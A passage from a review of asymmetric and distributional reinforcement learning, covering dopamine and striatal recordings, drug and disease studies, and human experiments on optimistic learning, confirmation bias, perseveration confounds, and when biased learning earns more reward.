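In *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex*, Muller, Butler and colleagues (2024) studied neurons that signal prediction errors in the macaque anterior cingulate cortex, a region at the front of the brain involved in risky decisions. In one dataset, the monkeys chose between pictures they had seen thousands of times, each linked to a known chance of reward. The 41 suitable neurons showed the same three features as the mouse dopamine neurons: different reversal points, different scaling of good and bad surprises, and a positive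 correlation between the two (R = 0.41). The monkeys already chose the better picture 98 percent of the time, so these neurons signalled prediction errors even though there was almost nothing left to learn. Some later step in the brain must therefore control how much learning an error produces.

To study learning itself, Muller and colleagues used a task in which the value of each picture changed every five to nine trials. Suppose a picture that had never been followed by a reward starts to be rewarded. A neuron with a high α+ raises its estimate quickly, so its response to the next reward shrinks sharply. A neuron with a low α+ keeps responding strongly because its estimate rises slowly. How quickly the response fades therefore shows how fast the neuron's estimate changes, separately from how strongly the neuron fires.

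The researchers compared four models of each neuron's firing. Depending on the model, good and bad surprises could differ in how strongly they affected firing, in how much they changed the estimate, in both, or in neither. The model with both differences predicted held-out data best, and the model with neither did worst. Among 33 neurons that met a stricter definition of a prediction-error signal, estimates of the learning asymmetry from separate halves of the data correlated at 0.62, so the differences between neurons were consistent.

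Firing asymmetry correlated only moderately with learning asymmetry (R = 0.37), accounting for about 14 percent of its measured variation. Noise in both measurements would weaken the correlation, so the true link may be stronger. Even so, firing asymmetry seems to be a poor substitute for learning rates when predicting what an individual neuron will learn.

Muller and colleagues found little evidence of the same pattern in other parts of the prefrontal cortex, though those areas had fewer neurons that signalled prediction errors. They don't know whether the cortex learns its own distribution or inherits one from dopamine neurons. One possible mechanism is normalisation, in which a neuron scales its response to a reward relative to other activity. This can produce the curved responses that a distributional code needs.

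### The upper and lower parts of the distribution

Lowet and colleagues looked for a representation of the reward distribution in the striatum. They trained mice to associate odours with nothing, with a sure 4 microlitres of water, or with an even chance of 2 or 6 microlitres. Two different odours signalled each of the three possibilities, so the researchers could separate a neuron's response to the gamble from its response to a particular smell. Across nearly 14,000 neurons, activity distinguished the gamble from the sure reward, although both had the same average.

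The mice licked equally in anticipation of the gamble and the sure reward. Their brains represented the risk, but their licking showed no preference for or against it. A distributional agent with a risk-neutral read-out would behave the same way. Licking is a weak measure of risk attitude, though, because the mice never had to choose between the two options.

D1 and D2 cells appear to represent different parts of the distribution. Lowet and colleagues' model builds on the finding that dopamine bursts strengthen the inputs to D1 cells, while pauses strengthen the inputs to D2 cells. In the model, D1 cells therefore learn more from good surprises and D2 cells more from bad ones. A D1 cell with a ratio of 0.75 would value the gamble at 5 microlitres, which is further from no reward than the sure 4, while a D2 cell with a ratio of 0.25 would value it at 3, which is closer. (D2 cells mostly fire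 less as value rises, but this doesn't change the distances.) Recordings from about 1,000 cells of each type showed this difference in how the population's responses were arranged.

To test whether this representation needed dopamine, the researchers destroyed many of the dopamine inputs on one side of the brain before training. On that side, the striatum still distinguished rewarded from unrewarded odours, but it was worse at distinguishing the gamble from the sure reward. In other mice, they used light to excite or inhibit D1 or D2 cells. When they simulated these interventions, a model that averages optimistic and pessimistic estimates predicted how licking changed for each odour better than most alternatives. A version based on quantiles did about as well as the one based on expectiles, so these experiments don't settle which the brain uses.

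Matias (2025), in *Broadly-projecting mesolimbic dopamine neurons implement a distributional critic across the striatum*, adds evidence for a quantile-like code. The recorded dopamine neurons that signalled only prediction errors sent their axons widely across the striatum, and they differed from one another in ways that fit such a code. If dopamine neurons do use this code, formulas for expectiles may poorly predict an animal's response to rare, large rewards.

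### Drugs and disease

Recordings show asymmetry in the brain, but experiments that change dopamine are better evidence that the asymmetry affects learning. Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine neurons, and many patients take L-DOPA, which the brain turns into dopamine. Frank, Seeberger and O'Reilly (2004) compared patients on and off medication and found that those off it learned better from negative outcomes than from positive ones. *How Dopamine Enhances an Optimism Bias in Humans* (Sharot, Guitart-Masip and colleagues, 2012) summarises the effect of the drugs as better learning from positive outcomes and worse learning from negative ones, which amounts to a higher asymmetry ratio.

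Sharot and colleagues gave L-DOPA to 21 healthy people on one day and a placebo on another. Each time, participants estimated their chances of suffering each of 40 misfortunes, such as robbery or Alzheimer's disease. After each estimate they saw the average risk for people like them, and later they estimated their own risk again. Someone who guessed a 20 percent chance of robbery and then saw an average of 30 percent had received bad news. How far they then raised their estimate shows how much they learned from it.

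L-DOPA made people adjust less after bad news, an effect seen in 76 percent of participants, but did not significantly change how much they adjusted after good news. Sharot and colleagues suggest that the drug fills in the dopamine pauses that normally signal disappointment. A separate group of 19 people took citalopram, which acts on serotonin, and showed no such effect, though the researchers did not confirm that the dose was high enough.

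The experiment shows that a dopamine drug can make beliefs more optimistic, but it is only indirect evidence about learning by trial and error, because participants read a statistic about each misfortune and never experienced an outcome. They also didn't choose between gambles, so the results do not show that L-DOPA made them risk-seeking.

DYT1 dystonia, a movement disorder caused by a single gene mutation, offers a more direct link to risk. In rodents with the mutation, inputs to the striatum strengthen more easily and weaken less easily than usual. If strengthening follows good surprises and weakening follows bad ones, people with the mutation should have a higher asymmetry ratio and prefer gambles. In *DYT1 dystonia increases risk taking in humans* (2016), Arkadir, Radulescu and colleagues found that patients took more risks than healthy people in a learning task, and that patients with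 more severe symptoms took more risks than those with milder ones. Other effects of living with the disease could have contributed.

### How background dopamine could shift the balance

Romero Pinto and Uchida propose that tonic dopamine (the level between bursts) can make learning asymmetric even when the firing of dopamine neurons is balanced. In their model, α+ depends on how strongly D1 receptors respond to a burst, and α− on how strongly D2 receptors respond to a pause. Both responses depend on the tonic level. When it rises, dopamine occupies so many D2 receptors that a brief pause frees fewer of them, while most D1 receptors remain empty and can still respond to a burst. Learning therefore shifts towards good surprises.

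A simplified calculation shows how large the effect could be. If D is the concentration of dopamine and K is the concentration that fills half the receptors, the share of receptors occupied is

D / (D + K)

and a small change in dopamine changes that share in proportion to

K / (D + K)²

Romero Pinto and Uchida put K at about 1,000 nanomolar for D1 receptors and 10 nanomolar for D2 receptors, and the normal background level of dopamine at roughly 50 to 100 nanomolar. In the table, α+ and α− are assumed to be proportional to the two sensitivities.

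| Background dopamine | D1 receptors occupied | D2 receptors occupied | Asymmetry ratio | Learned value of the 0¢/40¢ machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 nanomolar | 4.8% | 83.3% | 0.25 | 9.8¢ |
| 100 nanomolar | 9.1% | 90.9% | 0.50 | 20.0¢ |
| 200 nanomolar | 16.7% | 95.2% | 0.75 | 30.2¢ |

Doubling the background dopamine level would turn a balanced learner into a clearly optimistic one. The exact ratios should not be taken literally, because they also depend on the size of bursts and pauses and on how each type of cell turns receptor activity into learning. Researchers also disagree about whether D1 and D2 receptors differ this much in how tightly they bind dopamine.

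In the full model, D1 and D2 cells each store a quantity, and an option's value is the difference between the two. Both quantities fade a little over time. With equal learning rates, this fading shrinks the values of a gamble and a sure reward by the same proportion, so it doesn't create a risk attitude by itself.

Romero Pinto and Uchida tested the model on data from mice with damage to the habenula, a small brain structure linked to depression. The five mice with this damage licked more than seven control mice in response to odours that signalled uncertain rewards. The difference grew over several sessions, which suggests that the mice learned it. Unequal learning rates could explain the licking, but a change in sensitivity to reward could not. The dopamine response to the odour that signalled a 50 percent chance of reward had also moved closer to the response to the 90 percent odour.

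Romero Pinto and Uchida found that the dopamine neurons had not started to respond more strongly to good surprises than to bad ones, contrary to what Tian and Uchida had concluded in an earlier study of the same mice. The ratios between the two responses were more spread out than in control mice, but their average was the same. The neurons' resting firing rate, however, had risen. When Romero Pinto and Uchida entered the measured firing into a model of dopamine release, it predicted a higher background level of dopamine and greater sensitivity to bursts of firing than to pauses. Simulated mice with learning rates based on these sensitivities became optimistic, while simulated control mice did not.

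The researchers calculated the background level in the striatum from the firing of dopamine neurons instead of measuring it, which is the study's weak point. But their analysis shows why an average ratio near 0.5 in dopamine firing can't establish that an animal learns equally from good and bad surprises. Recording only the responses to surprises would have missed the change that best explains the mice's optimism.

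Human evidence fits the same idea. Cools and colleagues (2009) used brain scans to estimate how much dopamine people's brains can make, a rough indicator of the background level. People with a higher capacity learned better from gains, but not from losses. Bromocriptine, a drug that activates D2 receptors, shifted learning towards gains most in people with a low capacity, and Romero Pinto and Uchida's model reproduces this pattern qualitatively. *A Mechanistic Understanding of the Different Factors Affecting Adaptation and Flexibility* fitted a different model to the choices of 18 Parkinson's patients on and off medication. Of the fitted parameters, only the estimated background level differed significantly between the two conditions.

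In Cools and colleagues' study, people with more dopamine learned better from gains, whereas in Sharot and colleagues' study, L-DOPA weakened learning from bad news. Either result implies a higher asymmetry ratio. The results could differ because the tasks differed, or because one study compared different people and the other gave the same people a drug.

### A theory of depression

Botvinick and colleagues use unequal learning to explain a puzzle about depression. Many studies find that depressed people learn less from good outcomes but learn normally, or even more strongly, from bad ones. In rodents, prolonged mild stress silences many dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area but changes the remaining active ones little. If the brain lost neurons of every kind equally, however, both bursts and pauses would weaken, and learning from bad outcomes should suffer too.

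Botvinick and colleagues propose that depression mainly silences optimistic neurons. The remaining pessimistic neurons respond more strongly to bad surprises, so the population as a whole learns faster from bad surprises than from good ones (α− > α+). Learned values then fall, and they suggest that low mood directly expresses these low values. In their simulations, silencing the optimistic neurons produced low values, weaker responses to reward, unequal learning and risk aversion. The theory does not require depressed people to enjoy rewards less when they receive them, and researchers have found little evidence that they do.

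Botvinick and colleagues conjecture that the silenced dopamine neurons are optimistic ones, which they call the most speculative part of their theory. They argue that this is plausible because optimistic and pessimistic cells differ biologically in the striatum, and because optimism varies with location in the monkey cortex. Neither finding concerns these dopamine neurons. Results from some other animal models of depression conflict with the idea that dopamine neurons fall silent.

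Depressed people tend to avoid risk, in laboratory tasks and in everyday life, as the theory predicts. But this is weak evidence for unequal learning rates, because the hot stove effect could produce the same caution.

Romero Pinto and Uchida's model suggests that stress could also cause pessimism by silencing dopamine neurons of every kind, rather than mainly optimistic ones. The background level of dopamine would probably fall. D2 receptors would then respond more strongly to pauses relative to the D1 response to bursts, and learning would give relatively more weight to bad surprises. Recordings from stressed animals could distinguish the two explanations. If stress mainly silences optimistic neurons, the average asymmetry ratio of the neurons that stay active should drop. If the lower background level is responsible, that average should stay near 0.5 while dopamine in the striatum falls.

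## Do people learn more from good surprises than from bad ones?

The machine that pays 0¢ or 40¢ comes from *Neural Prediction Errors Reveal a Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement-Learning Process in the Human Brain* (Niv, Edlund and colleagues, 2012), in which 16 adults chose between it and a machine that always paid 20¢. Most came to prefer the sure 20¢, and players whose choices implied a larger α− relative to α+ avoided the gamble more.

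Yet many experiments in which people choose between two uncertain options suggest a larger α+. The results disagree partly because the tasks differ and partly because researchers never observe a person's learning rates directly. They estimate them by finding the rates that make a model's choices most like the person's, and the estimates can be wrong if the model leaves something out.

### A sure 20¢ against a learned gamble

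Niv and colleagues gave each player five slot machines. Two always paid nothing, one always paid 20¢, one always paid 40¢, and one paid 0¢ or 40¢ with equal chance. Players had to learn the payouts by playing, and they earned about $51 each. Only 30 of the 234 trials offered the choice between the sure 20¢ and the gamble. On another 104 trials, players saw only one machine and had to choose it, which weakens the hot stove effect. The researchers also made the gamble pay out exactly four times in every eight plays, which kept luck from making some players more cautious than others.

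By the last session, players picked the better machine 95 percent of the time when one was clearly better. Most preferred the sure 20¢ and only a few preferred the gamble, though individual preferences shifted between sessions. The 62 players in *Valence biases in reinforcement learning shift across adolescence and modulate subsequent memory* played for points and were similarly cautious. They chose the gamble 37 percent of the time when it had the same average payoff as the sure option.

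Niv and colleagues compared three models of the players' choices. In the simplest, players have one learning rate, and any caution comes from the hot stove effect. The second adds curved utility, and the third has two learning rates, one for good surprises and one for bad. A second learning rate improved the fit significantly for 14 of the 16 players, and curved utility did so for 6. In a direct comparison, the model with two learning rates fitted better than the one with curved utility for 15 of the 16. The higher a player's fitted learning rate for bad surprises relative to good ones, the more often that player took the sure 20¢, with a correlation of 0.90.

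That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the learning rates and the measure of caution came from the same choices. If a player keeps taking the sure 20¢, a model with two learning rates can account for it almost only by raising α−. Brain scans gave a more independent check. Activity in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum, tracked prediction errors during the game. When a machine appears, the prediction error should equal that machine's learned value, so Niv and colleagues could estimate each machine's value from this activity on trials where it appeared alone. Players whose brain activity indicated a higher value for the sure 20¢ relative to the gamble also chose the sure 20¢ more often (r = 0.60). With a single learning rate, the two values should have been about equal on these trials.

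If curved utility explained the players' risk attitudes, the scans should also have shown a bend in the values of the sure 0¢, 20¢ and 40¢ machines, with a stronger bend in players with stronger risk attitudes. Niv and colleagues found no such link. A null result from 16 people can't rule out curvature, but a smooth utility curve is nearly straight over sums this small, so curvature would be a surprising explanation. They also found no sign that players with different risk attitudes had different brain responses to the wins and blanks themselves. Any unequal weighting may therefore happen later, when the brain learns from an error.

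Niv and colleagues did not test a model with both unequal learning rates and curved utility. Oba, Katahira and Ohira (2021) tested one in *A learning mechanism shaping risk preferences*. Their 51 players chose between a sure ¥10 and an even chance of ¥0 or ¥20, and in a separate block they faced the same amounts as losses. They took the gamble 36.5 percent of the time for gains and 48.8 percent for losses. The model with both features fitted better than a model with only one. For gains, the share of gambles taken correlated at 0.48 with the asymmetry index and 0.69 with utility curvature. Together, these two measures accounted for about two thirds of the differences between players.

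The best version of the model also gave each player separate learning rates for gains and losses. One pair of rates would have produced the same caution in both blocks. Oba and colleagues' results therefore support unequal learning as one cause of people's risk attitudes, but not the idea that a person has the same asymmetry ratio in every task.

### When people choose between two gambles

The best-known evidence for optimistic learning comes from tasks without a sure option. *Devaluation of Unchosen Options* (Zhou, Guo and Yu, 2020) describes an experiment by Lefebvre and colleagues (2017) in which 50 people repeatedly chose between two symbols, drawn from four fixed pairs. Each symbol paid €0.50 or nothing. In one pair both symbols paid 75 percent of the time, in another both paid 25 percent, and in the other two, one symbol paid more often. People tended to settle on one symbol even when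 the two were equally good. A model with two learning rates fitted their choices better than a model with one, and among the people it fitted better, α+ was significantly larger than α−.

A larger α+ makes a person settle on one symbol. Wins raise the estimate of the chosen symbol by more than blanks lower it, so that estimate stays high. The estimate of the other symbol doesn't change because the person never sees what it would have paid.

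Palminteri, Lefebvre and colleagues (2017), in *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning*, studied what happens when people also see the payout of the option they rejected. They ran two experiments with 20 people each. In the first, people saw only the payout of the option they chose, and α+ was again larger than α−, with an average asymmetry index of about 0.43 (a τ of roughly 0.72). In the second, people saw both payouts. They still learned more from good surprises about the option they chose, but more from bad surprises about the option they rejected.

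When a player picks the left machine over the right one, a win on the left and a blank on the right both suggest that the choice was correct. People learned most from these outcomes, so Palminteri and colleagues call the pattern confirmation bias. If people gave more weight to good news in general, they would have learned more from wins on both machines. The best-fitting model had just two learning rates, one for outcomes that confirm a choice and one for outcomes that count against it. It scored 155, where lower is better. A model with one rate for all good surprises and another for all bad ones scored 181, slightly worse than a model with a single learning rate.

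Confirmation bias could give two people with identical learning rates opposite risk attitudes because they started with different choices. Suppose a player chooses between a machine that pays 0¢ or 40¢ and a sure 20¢, and sees the payouts of both. The player learns three times as much from outcomes that confirm their choice as from outcomes that contradict it, which is close to the average in the second experiment. If they keep choosing the machine, their estimate of its value drifts towards 30¢, so it looks better than the sure money. If they keep choosing the sure money, their estimate of the machine's value drifts towards 10¢, so it looks worse.

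The bias also seems to depend on people choosing for themselves. *choice explains positivity and confirmation bias* summarises four experiments by Chambon and colleagues (2020) that mixed free choices with forced ones. Confirmation bias appeared only for free choices. This held whether rewards were common or rare, and whether people chose by pressing a button or by not pressing it. A win is equally good news after a free or a forced choice, so a general preference for good news doesn't easily explain these results.

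Forced trials made up almost half of Niv and colleagues' experiment. This might explain why their players showed no optimism, but not why α− was larger. The study of 62 players estimated separate learning rates for free and forced trials and found a higher asymmetry index for free choices, in line with Chambon and colleagues, but the median index was negative for both kinds of trial.

### Studies that find the opposite

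*The computational roots of positivity and confirmation biases in reinforcement learning*, a review, argues that learning rates are generally higher for good surprises than for bad ones, across tasks and species. There are clear exceptions. According to Oba and colleagues' summary, Gershman (2015) found a larger α− at every reward probability he tested. Niv and colleagues' players also tended to learn more from bad surprises. In the study of 62 players, the asymmetry index averaged −0.22, which is a τ of 0.39. A learner with that ratio would value the 0/40 machine at 15.6 points instead of 20. The standard deviation of the index was 0.50, so many players must have learned about equally from both kinds of surprise, or more from good ones.

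In that study, adolescents gambled less than either children or adults, contrary to its prediction that they would gamble most. The fitted α− rose until about 18 and then fell, while α+ did not change reliably with age.

The two groups of studies need to be interpreted differently because unequal learning rates show up as a risk attitude when one option is certain, but not when both options pay the same prize with different probabilities, as in Lefebvre and colleagues' task. In that task, the evidence for a larger α+ comes mostly from how readily people repeat a choice after winning or getting nothing, and people may repeat choices for many other reasons.

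### A surprise just before the choice

Surprises may also affect risk-taking directly, without first changing what a person has learned. Moeller, Grohn and colleagues (2021), in *An association between prediction errors and risk-seeking*, had 27 people learn how many points four pictures tended to pay. Two pictures averaged 60 points and two averaged 40. Within each pair, one picture's payouts varied widely (a standard deviation of 20 points) and the other's varied little (5 points).

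After some practice, a player who doesn't yet know which pictures will appear should expect about 50 points. If both 60-point pictures appear, that is a positive prediction error of 10, and if both 40-point pictures appear, it is a negative one of the same size. Moeller and colleagues proposed that this surprise briefly changes how much people like variability. In their model, the value of a picture at the moment of choice is

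Q + tanh(ωδ) · S

where Q is the learned average, S is the learned spread, δ is the surprise when the pictures appear, and ω sets how strongly the surprise matters. The function tanh keeps the weight on the spread between −1 and 1. The spread is the average distance of a payout from Q, so it is about 16 points for the variable pictures and 4 for the steady ones. With an ω of 0.05, the variable 60-point picture is worth 67.4 and the steady one 61.8, so the player takes the risk. Among the 40-point pictures, the variable one is worth 32.6 and the steady one 38.2, so the player avoids it.

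As the model predicted, people favoured the variable picture when both averages were high and the steady one when both were low. They took the risk about 12 percentage points more often with the high pairs. Unequal learning rates don't easily explain this, because they shift the value of two equally variable pictures by the same number of points, whatever their averages. A model with unequal rates fitted the choices as a whole slightly better than Moeller and colleagues' own model, but when the team simulated players with the fitted rates, the difference between high and low pairs was too small. The two effects could well operate together.

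The experiment can't fully separate surprise from the size of the rewards, because high-reward pairs always came as the pleasant surprise. Moeller and colleagues tested a model in which the expected reward itself changes people's risk attitude, but it fitted poorly. One unusual utility curve could also reproduce the preferences, though it explained the full set of choices less well. In any case, learning rates alone can't predict which gambles a person will take if their attitude to the same gamble depends on what they expected a second earlier.

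### How a habit can look like optimism

Perseveration is the tendency to repeat a choice whatever its outcome was. Katahira pointed out in 2018 that a model without perseveration will tend to mistake it for unequal learning. A common way to include it is to keep a trace, C, of how often the person has recently chosen each option, and to add it to the softmax rule:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[(V_A − V_B)/T + φ(C_A − C_B)]))

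After each choice, the chosen option's trace moves a fixed fraction of the way towards 1, and the other option's trace moves the same fraction of the way towards 0. The parameter φ sets the strength of the habit.

Suppose three different players each value two machines at 20¢ apiece, and each machine pays either 0¢ or 40¢. Each player picks the left machine and sees only its payout. The table shows how likely each player is to pick the left machine again at a temperature of 5.

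| Player | Repeats after a win | Repeats after a blank |
|---|---|---|
| Both learning rates 0.2, no habit | 69% | 31% |
| Both learning rates 0.2, habit worth 2¢ | 77% | 40% |
| α+ of 0.3, α− of 0.1, no habit | 77% | 40% |

The last two players are indistinguishable here because the habit adds to the effect of a win and cancels part of the effect of a blank, as a high α+ and a low α− would. But they have different attitudes to risk. In the long run, the unequal learner values each machine at 30¢ and would turn down a sure 25¢ to play it. The player with the habit values each machine at 20¢ on average, so any reluctance to take the 25¢ comes from the habit. The habit would make that player equally reluctant to switch away from a sure option.

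Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, tested how much of the reported optimism is habit. They ran a version of Palminteri and colleagues' task online with 143 people. A model with unequal learning rates and no habit showed the usual bias, whether people saw one payout or two. When the researchers added a habit that builds up over several choices, the bias disappeared in both cases. When the habit depended only on the most recent choice, some of the bias remained. Palminteri and colleagues had checked for habit in 2017, but only for this one-choice kind.

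Sugawara and Katahira then reanalysed the earlier data. In Palminteri and colleagues' first experiment, the difference between α+ and α− disappeared. In the second, a weak confirmation pattern remained, but the difference between good and bad surprises was no longer significant for either the chosen or the rejected option. In Niv and colleagues' data, however, the players had almost no habit of repeating choices, and α− remained larger than α+ in every version of the model. This study has the clearest link to risk attitudes and held up best against the criticism, but it had only 16 players.

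In reply, *Choice-confirmation bias and gradual perseveration in human reinforcement learning* (2023) pooled nine experiments with 363 people and 126,192 trials, including data from researchers who had questioned the bias. Adding a gradual habit to the learning model made the confirmation bias significantly smaller, but it remained significant in most of the experiments and in the pooled analysis.

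That reply assumes that fitting a model with both processes can separate their effects. Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran, in *Learning asymmetry or perseveration?*, show that it often can't. Using data from ten experiments, they estimated how strongly each person tended to repeat choices, assuming equal learning rates. They then simulated players with those tendencies and equal learning rates, and fitted the combined model to the simulated choices. The fits showed a false confirmation bias in nearly every experiment, even though the model had a separate parameter for repeating choices.

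The main reason is that each person makes too few choices. To keep estimates from short experiments reasonable, researchers usually specify in advance which parameter values are plausible, and the usual assumptions pull the estimated strength of the habit towards zero. Repeated choices that the habit no longer accounts for are then attributed to unequal learning rates. Dropping these assumptions reduces the problem, but Vidal-Perez and colleagues found that only an impractical number of trials removes it entirely.

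They address this by comparing the fitted bias with the bias that the same procedure finds in simulated players who learn evenly and merely repeat themselves, rather than with zero. Several published results fail this stricter test, but others pass it, as does the combined evidence from all ten experiments. Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri (2025), in *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning*, also cite a meta-analysis that detects both processes in people, and compare how useful each one is. The evidence suggests that confirmation bias is real but considerably smaller than the original fits implied, and that a fitted τ of 0.72 from a short experiment without a sure option is a poor guide to how a person will treat gambles.

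### Starting from the wrong expectation

A model also needs an assumption about what people expect before their first trial, and a wrong one can make even-handed learning look asymmetric. Suppose a player has a learning rate of 0.2 for all surprises and starts by expecting nothing from the 0¢/40¢ machine, but a researcher assumes the player expects 20¢. The first pull wins 40¢, so the player's estimate rises by 8¢. The researcher thinks the surprise was only 20¢ and infers a learning rate of 0.4. The next pull is a blank, and the player's estimate falls from 8¢ by 1.6¢. The researcher thinks it fell from 28¢ and infers a learning rate of about 0.06. The player therefore appears to learn seven times as fast from wins as from blanks.

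If the researcher assumes too low a starting value, the opposite error occurs and the player looks pessimistic. More trials reduce the distortion, but people in Lefebvre and colleagues' experiment saw each pair only 24 times.

Ni, Sun and Li (2023), in *The shadowing effect of initial expectation on learning asymmetry*, estimated each person's starting value. In their first experiment, people chose between options with fixed chances of a gain or a loss. When the researchers set the starting value halfway between the two possible outcomes, α+ and α− did not differ significantly. When they estimated it, α− was clearly larger for both gains and losses. The estimated starting values were low, averaging 0.17 on a scale where a win is 1 and no win is 0. In a second experiment, with 30 people and chances that drifted over time, α− was larger for gains, losses and a mixture of the two.

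This could mean that some reported optimism is really a low starting expectation. It could also mean that the low starting values are capturing a habit of repeating choices, known as perseveration. Someone who expects little from untried options will tend to stay with the first one that gives a reward, which looks much like that habit. If a model explains the repetition through low starting values, a low α− is no longer needed to explain it, so the fitted α− can rise.

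Niv and colleagues' result doesn't seem to depend on the choice of starting values. They set them all to zero, which could have exaggerated α−, but they also let the model learn faster on the first few trials. They got similar results when they left out the practice trials and started every machine at its true average.

### Forgetting, fading and shrinking rewards

Zhou and colleagues propose that people gradually come to expect less from options they don't choose. In their model, people believe that the chance of a reward can change at any time, so after each trial their estimate for an unchosen option drifts towards what they expect of options in general. In the fitted model, that general expectation was a 19 percent chance of reward, although the true average was 50 percent, and the estimate moved about 8 percent of the remaining distance per trial. With those numbers, if a player values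 a 0¢/40¢ machine at 20¢ and then ignores it for ten trials, the estimate falls to about 13¢ even though the player has seen no bad payouts from it in that time.

This model predicted the choices of 40 of the 49 people in the reanalysis better than a model with unequal learning rates did. Zhou and colleagues also used it to simulate players, then fitted two learning rates to the simulated choices. The fits gave an average α+ of 0.34 and an α− of 0.11, suggesting a strong optimistic bias even though the simulated players weighed good and bad surprises equally. The comparison did not include a model with both unequal rates and a gradual habit, so it doesn't show that fading predicts choices better than every version of the optimistic account. Fading would also affect risk attitudes differently from unequal rates, since a neglected sure option would lose value just as a neglected gamble does.

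Learning rates may also change during an experiment. *Learning From Success or Failure?* studied the Iowa Gambling Task, a card game in which some decks lose money in the long run. People showed an optimistic bias that remained after correcting for repeated choices but disappeared when the model allowed learning rates to change over time. The data could not settle which model was right, because 55 people's choices favoured fixed rates and 54 people's favoured changing ones.

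The same risk attitudes could arise with equal learning rates because of how the brain responds to reward. When neurons normalise rewards, each extra unit of reward adds less to their response than the one before. *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning* shows that learning from these scaled rewards creates an asymmetry between good and bad surprises, and can explain differences in risk attitude that researchers usually attribute to unequal learning rates.

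Scaled rewards, like curved utility, should make the values of sure amounts nonlinear. Niv and colleagues' brain scans showed no curvature that correlated with risk attitudes, but participants' choices in Oba and colleagues' study suggest some curvature, so scaled rewards may still contribute to risk attitudes.

### Asking people what they expect

Habits of choice matter less when people state their expectations directly. In *Children are full of optimism, but those rose-tinted glasses are fading* (Habicht, Bowler and colleagues, 2022), 99 young people played a game in which they powered a rocket by pressing buttons quickly. Before each flight, they predicted how many gold coins, from one to seven, the next planet would offer. They saw the true number afterwards even if the rocket failed to arrive, so avoidance could not keep them from seeing good news.

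All three age groups (8–9, 12–13 and 16–17) expected more coins than the planets offered. The youngest were the most optimistic, and in the fitted models this came from a low α−. Optimistic starting expectations are a less likely explanation, because the model estimated those separately and their effect should have faded during the game, whereas the children's optimism grew.

This study and the study of 62 players, in which α− was larger on average, both found that α− rises between childhood and late adolescence. Their results differ in the overall level of optimism, which could depend on whether people have to predict a reward or choose between a gamble and a sure thing. Nobody in the rocket game could turn down a planet for a sure number of coins, so the experiment doesn't show whether children's inflated expectations make them seek risk.

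Optimistic learning also appears outside the laboratory. *Neurocognitive biases from the lab to real life* (Vandendriessche and Palminteri, 2023) discusses a study by Villano and colleagues in which 625 university students predicted their grades over four semesters. On average, the students changed their predictions more when their grades were better than expected than when they were worse. The bias was weaker in students with symptoms of anxiety and depression. However, grades are less controlled feedback than slot machine results, because a student who does badly may plan to work harder and so have a good reason not to lower the next prediction by much.

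A similar dispute surrounds the belief-updating task that Sharot and colleagues used in their L-DOPA experiment. People usually adjust their estimate of a personal risk more after good news than after bad news, but Shah and colleagues argued in 2016 that an unbiased person could produce this result. Suppose someone believes that the average risk of robbery is 30 percent and puts their own risk at 20 percent because they live in a quiet area. They then learn that the average is 25 percent, which is good news, and sensibly lower their own estimate a little. In the standard analysis, researchers compare 25 percent with the person's own 20 percent, so they count the information as bad news and the lower estimate as a failure to learn from it. Garrett and Sharot replied that the bias remains when researchers also ask people what they believe the average to be. As with a wrongly assumed starting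 value, researchers can't tell whether a surprise was good or bad unless they know what the person expected.

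## When does unequal learning earn more reward?

An agent that learns unequally misjudges the value of almost every gamble, but it can still earn more than an even-handed one. Reward depends on the agent's choices, and wrong estimates can improve those choices if they make the better option stand out. If unequal learning always reduced reward, evolution should have removed the bias from animals, and designers who tune agents for reward would tend to remove it too.

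### Pulling two values apart

Cazé and van der Meer (2013), in *Adaptive properties of differential learning rates for positive and negative outcomes*, compared an optimistic, a pessimistic and an even-handed learner on simple choice tasks. The optimistic learner did best when the two options paid off 10 and 20 percent of the time, and the pessimistic learner did best when they paid off 80 and 90 percent of the time.

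The formula for the learned value shows why. In the table, each machine pays 40¢ or nothing, and the agent uses the softmax rule at a temperature of 5. The percentages assume each estimate has settled at its long-run value.

| Learner | Values learned at 10% and 20% | Picks the better machine | Values learned at 80% and 90% | Picks the better machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α+ twice α− | 7.3¢ and 13.3¢ | 77% | 35.6¢ and 37.9¢ | 61% |
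| Equal rates | 4.0¢ and 8.0¢ | 69% | 32.0¢ and 36.0¢ | 69% |
| α− twice α+ | 2.1¢ and 4.4¢ | 61% | 26.7¢ and 32.7¢ | 77% |

A learned value can't rise above the prize or fall below zero. Optimism lifts two low values away from the floor and spreads them out, but it squeezes two high values against the ceiling. Pessimism does the reverse. The gap is widest when the two learned values are equally far from half the prize, which happens when

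α+/α− = 1/√(o₁o₂)

where o₁ and o₂ are the odds of winning on each machine. For chances of 10 and 20 percent the odds are 1/9 and 1/4, so the best ratio is 6. The agent then values the machines at 16¢ and 24¢, although they are worth 4¢ and 8¢, and picks the better one 83 percent of the time. For chances on either side of 50 percent, such as 25 and 75, equal rates give the widest gap.

With α+ twice α−, the agent earns only about 0.3¢ more per pull than the even-handed agent. The even-handed agent could also pick the better machine 77 percent of the time if its temperature fell from 5 to 3.3. So the wider gap helps mainly when something keeps the agent from choosing more precisely.

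People don't seem to adjust their learning in this way. Lefebvre, Summerfield and Bogacz (2022) point out in *A normative account of confirmation bias during reinforcement learning* that Gershman (2015) and Chambon and colleagues (2020) found similar learning rates whether rewards were rare or common. If human optimism does earn reward, it must do so for some other reason.

### Confirmation bias and noisy choices

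Lefebvre and colleagues studied agents that see the payouts of both options. Confirmation bias makes such an agent overvalue the option it usually picks and undervalue the other. If it usually picks the better option, the bias widens the gap between its estimates of the two, whether rewards are rare or common. This makes confirmation bias more dependable than plain optimism or pessimism when an agent doesn't know what kind of task it will face.

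In the simulations, agents chose between two options that each paid 1 or 0, with 45 pairs of reward probabilities and 1,024 trials. When agents always took the option with the higher estimate, a learner that averaged all past payouts earned about 0.2 percent more than the best learner with confirmation bias. At temperatures of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, where higher values make choices more random, the biased learner earned 1.6, 4.6 and 5.5 percent more than the averaging learner. The advantage disappeared when choices became almost random, because the estimates then had little effect on them.

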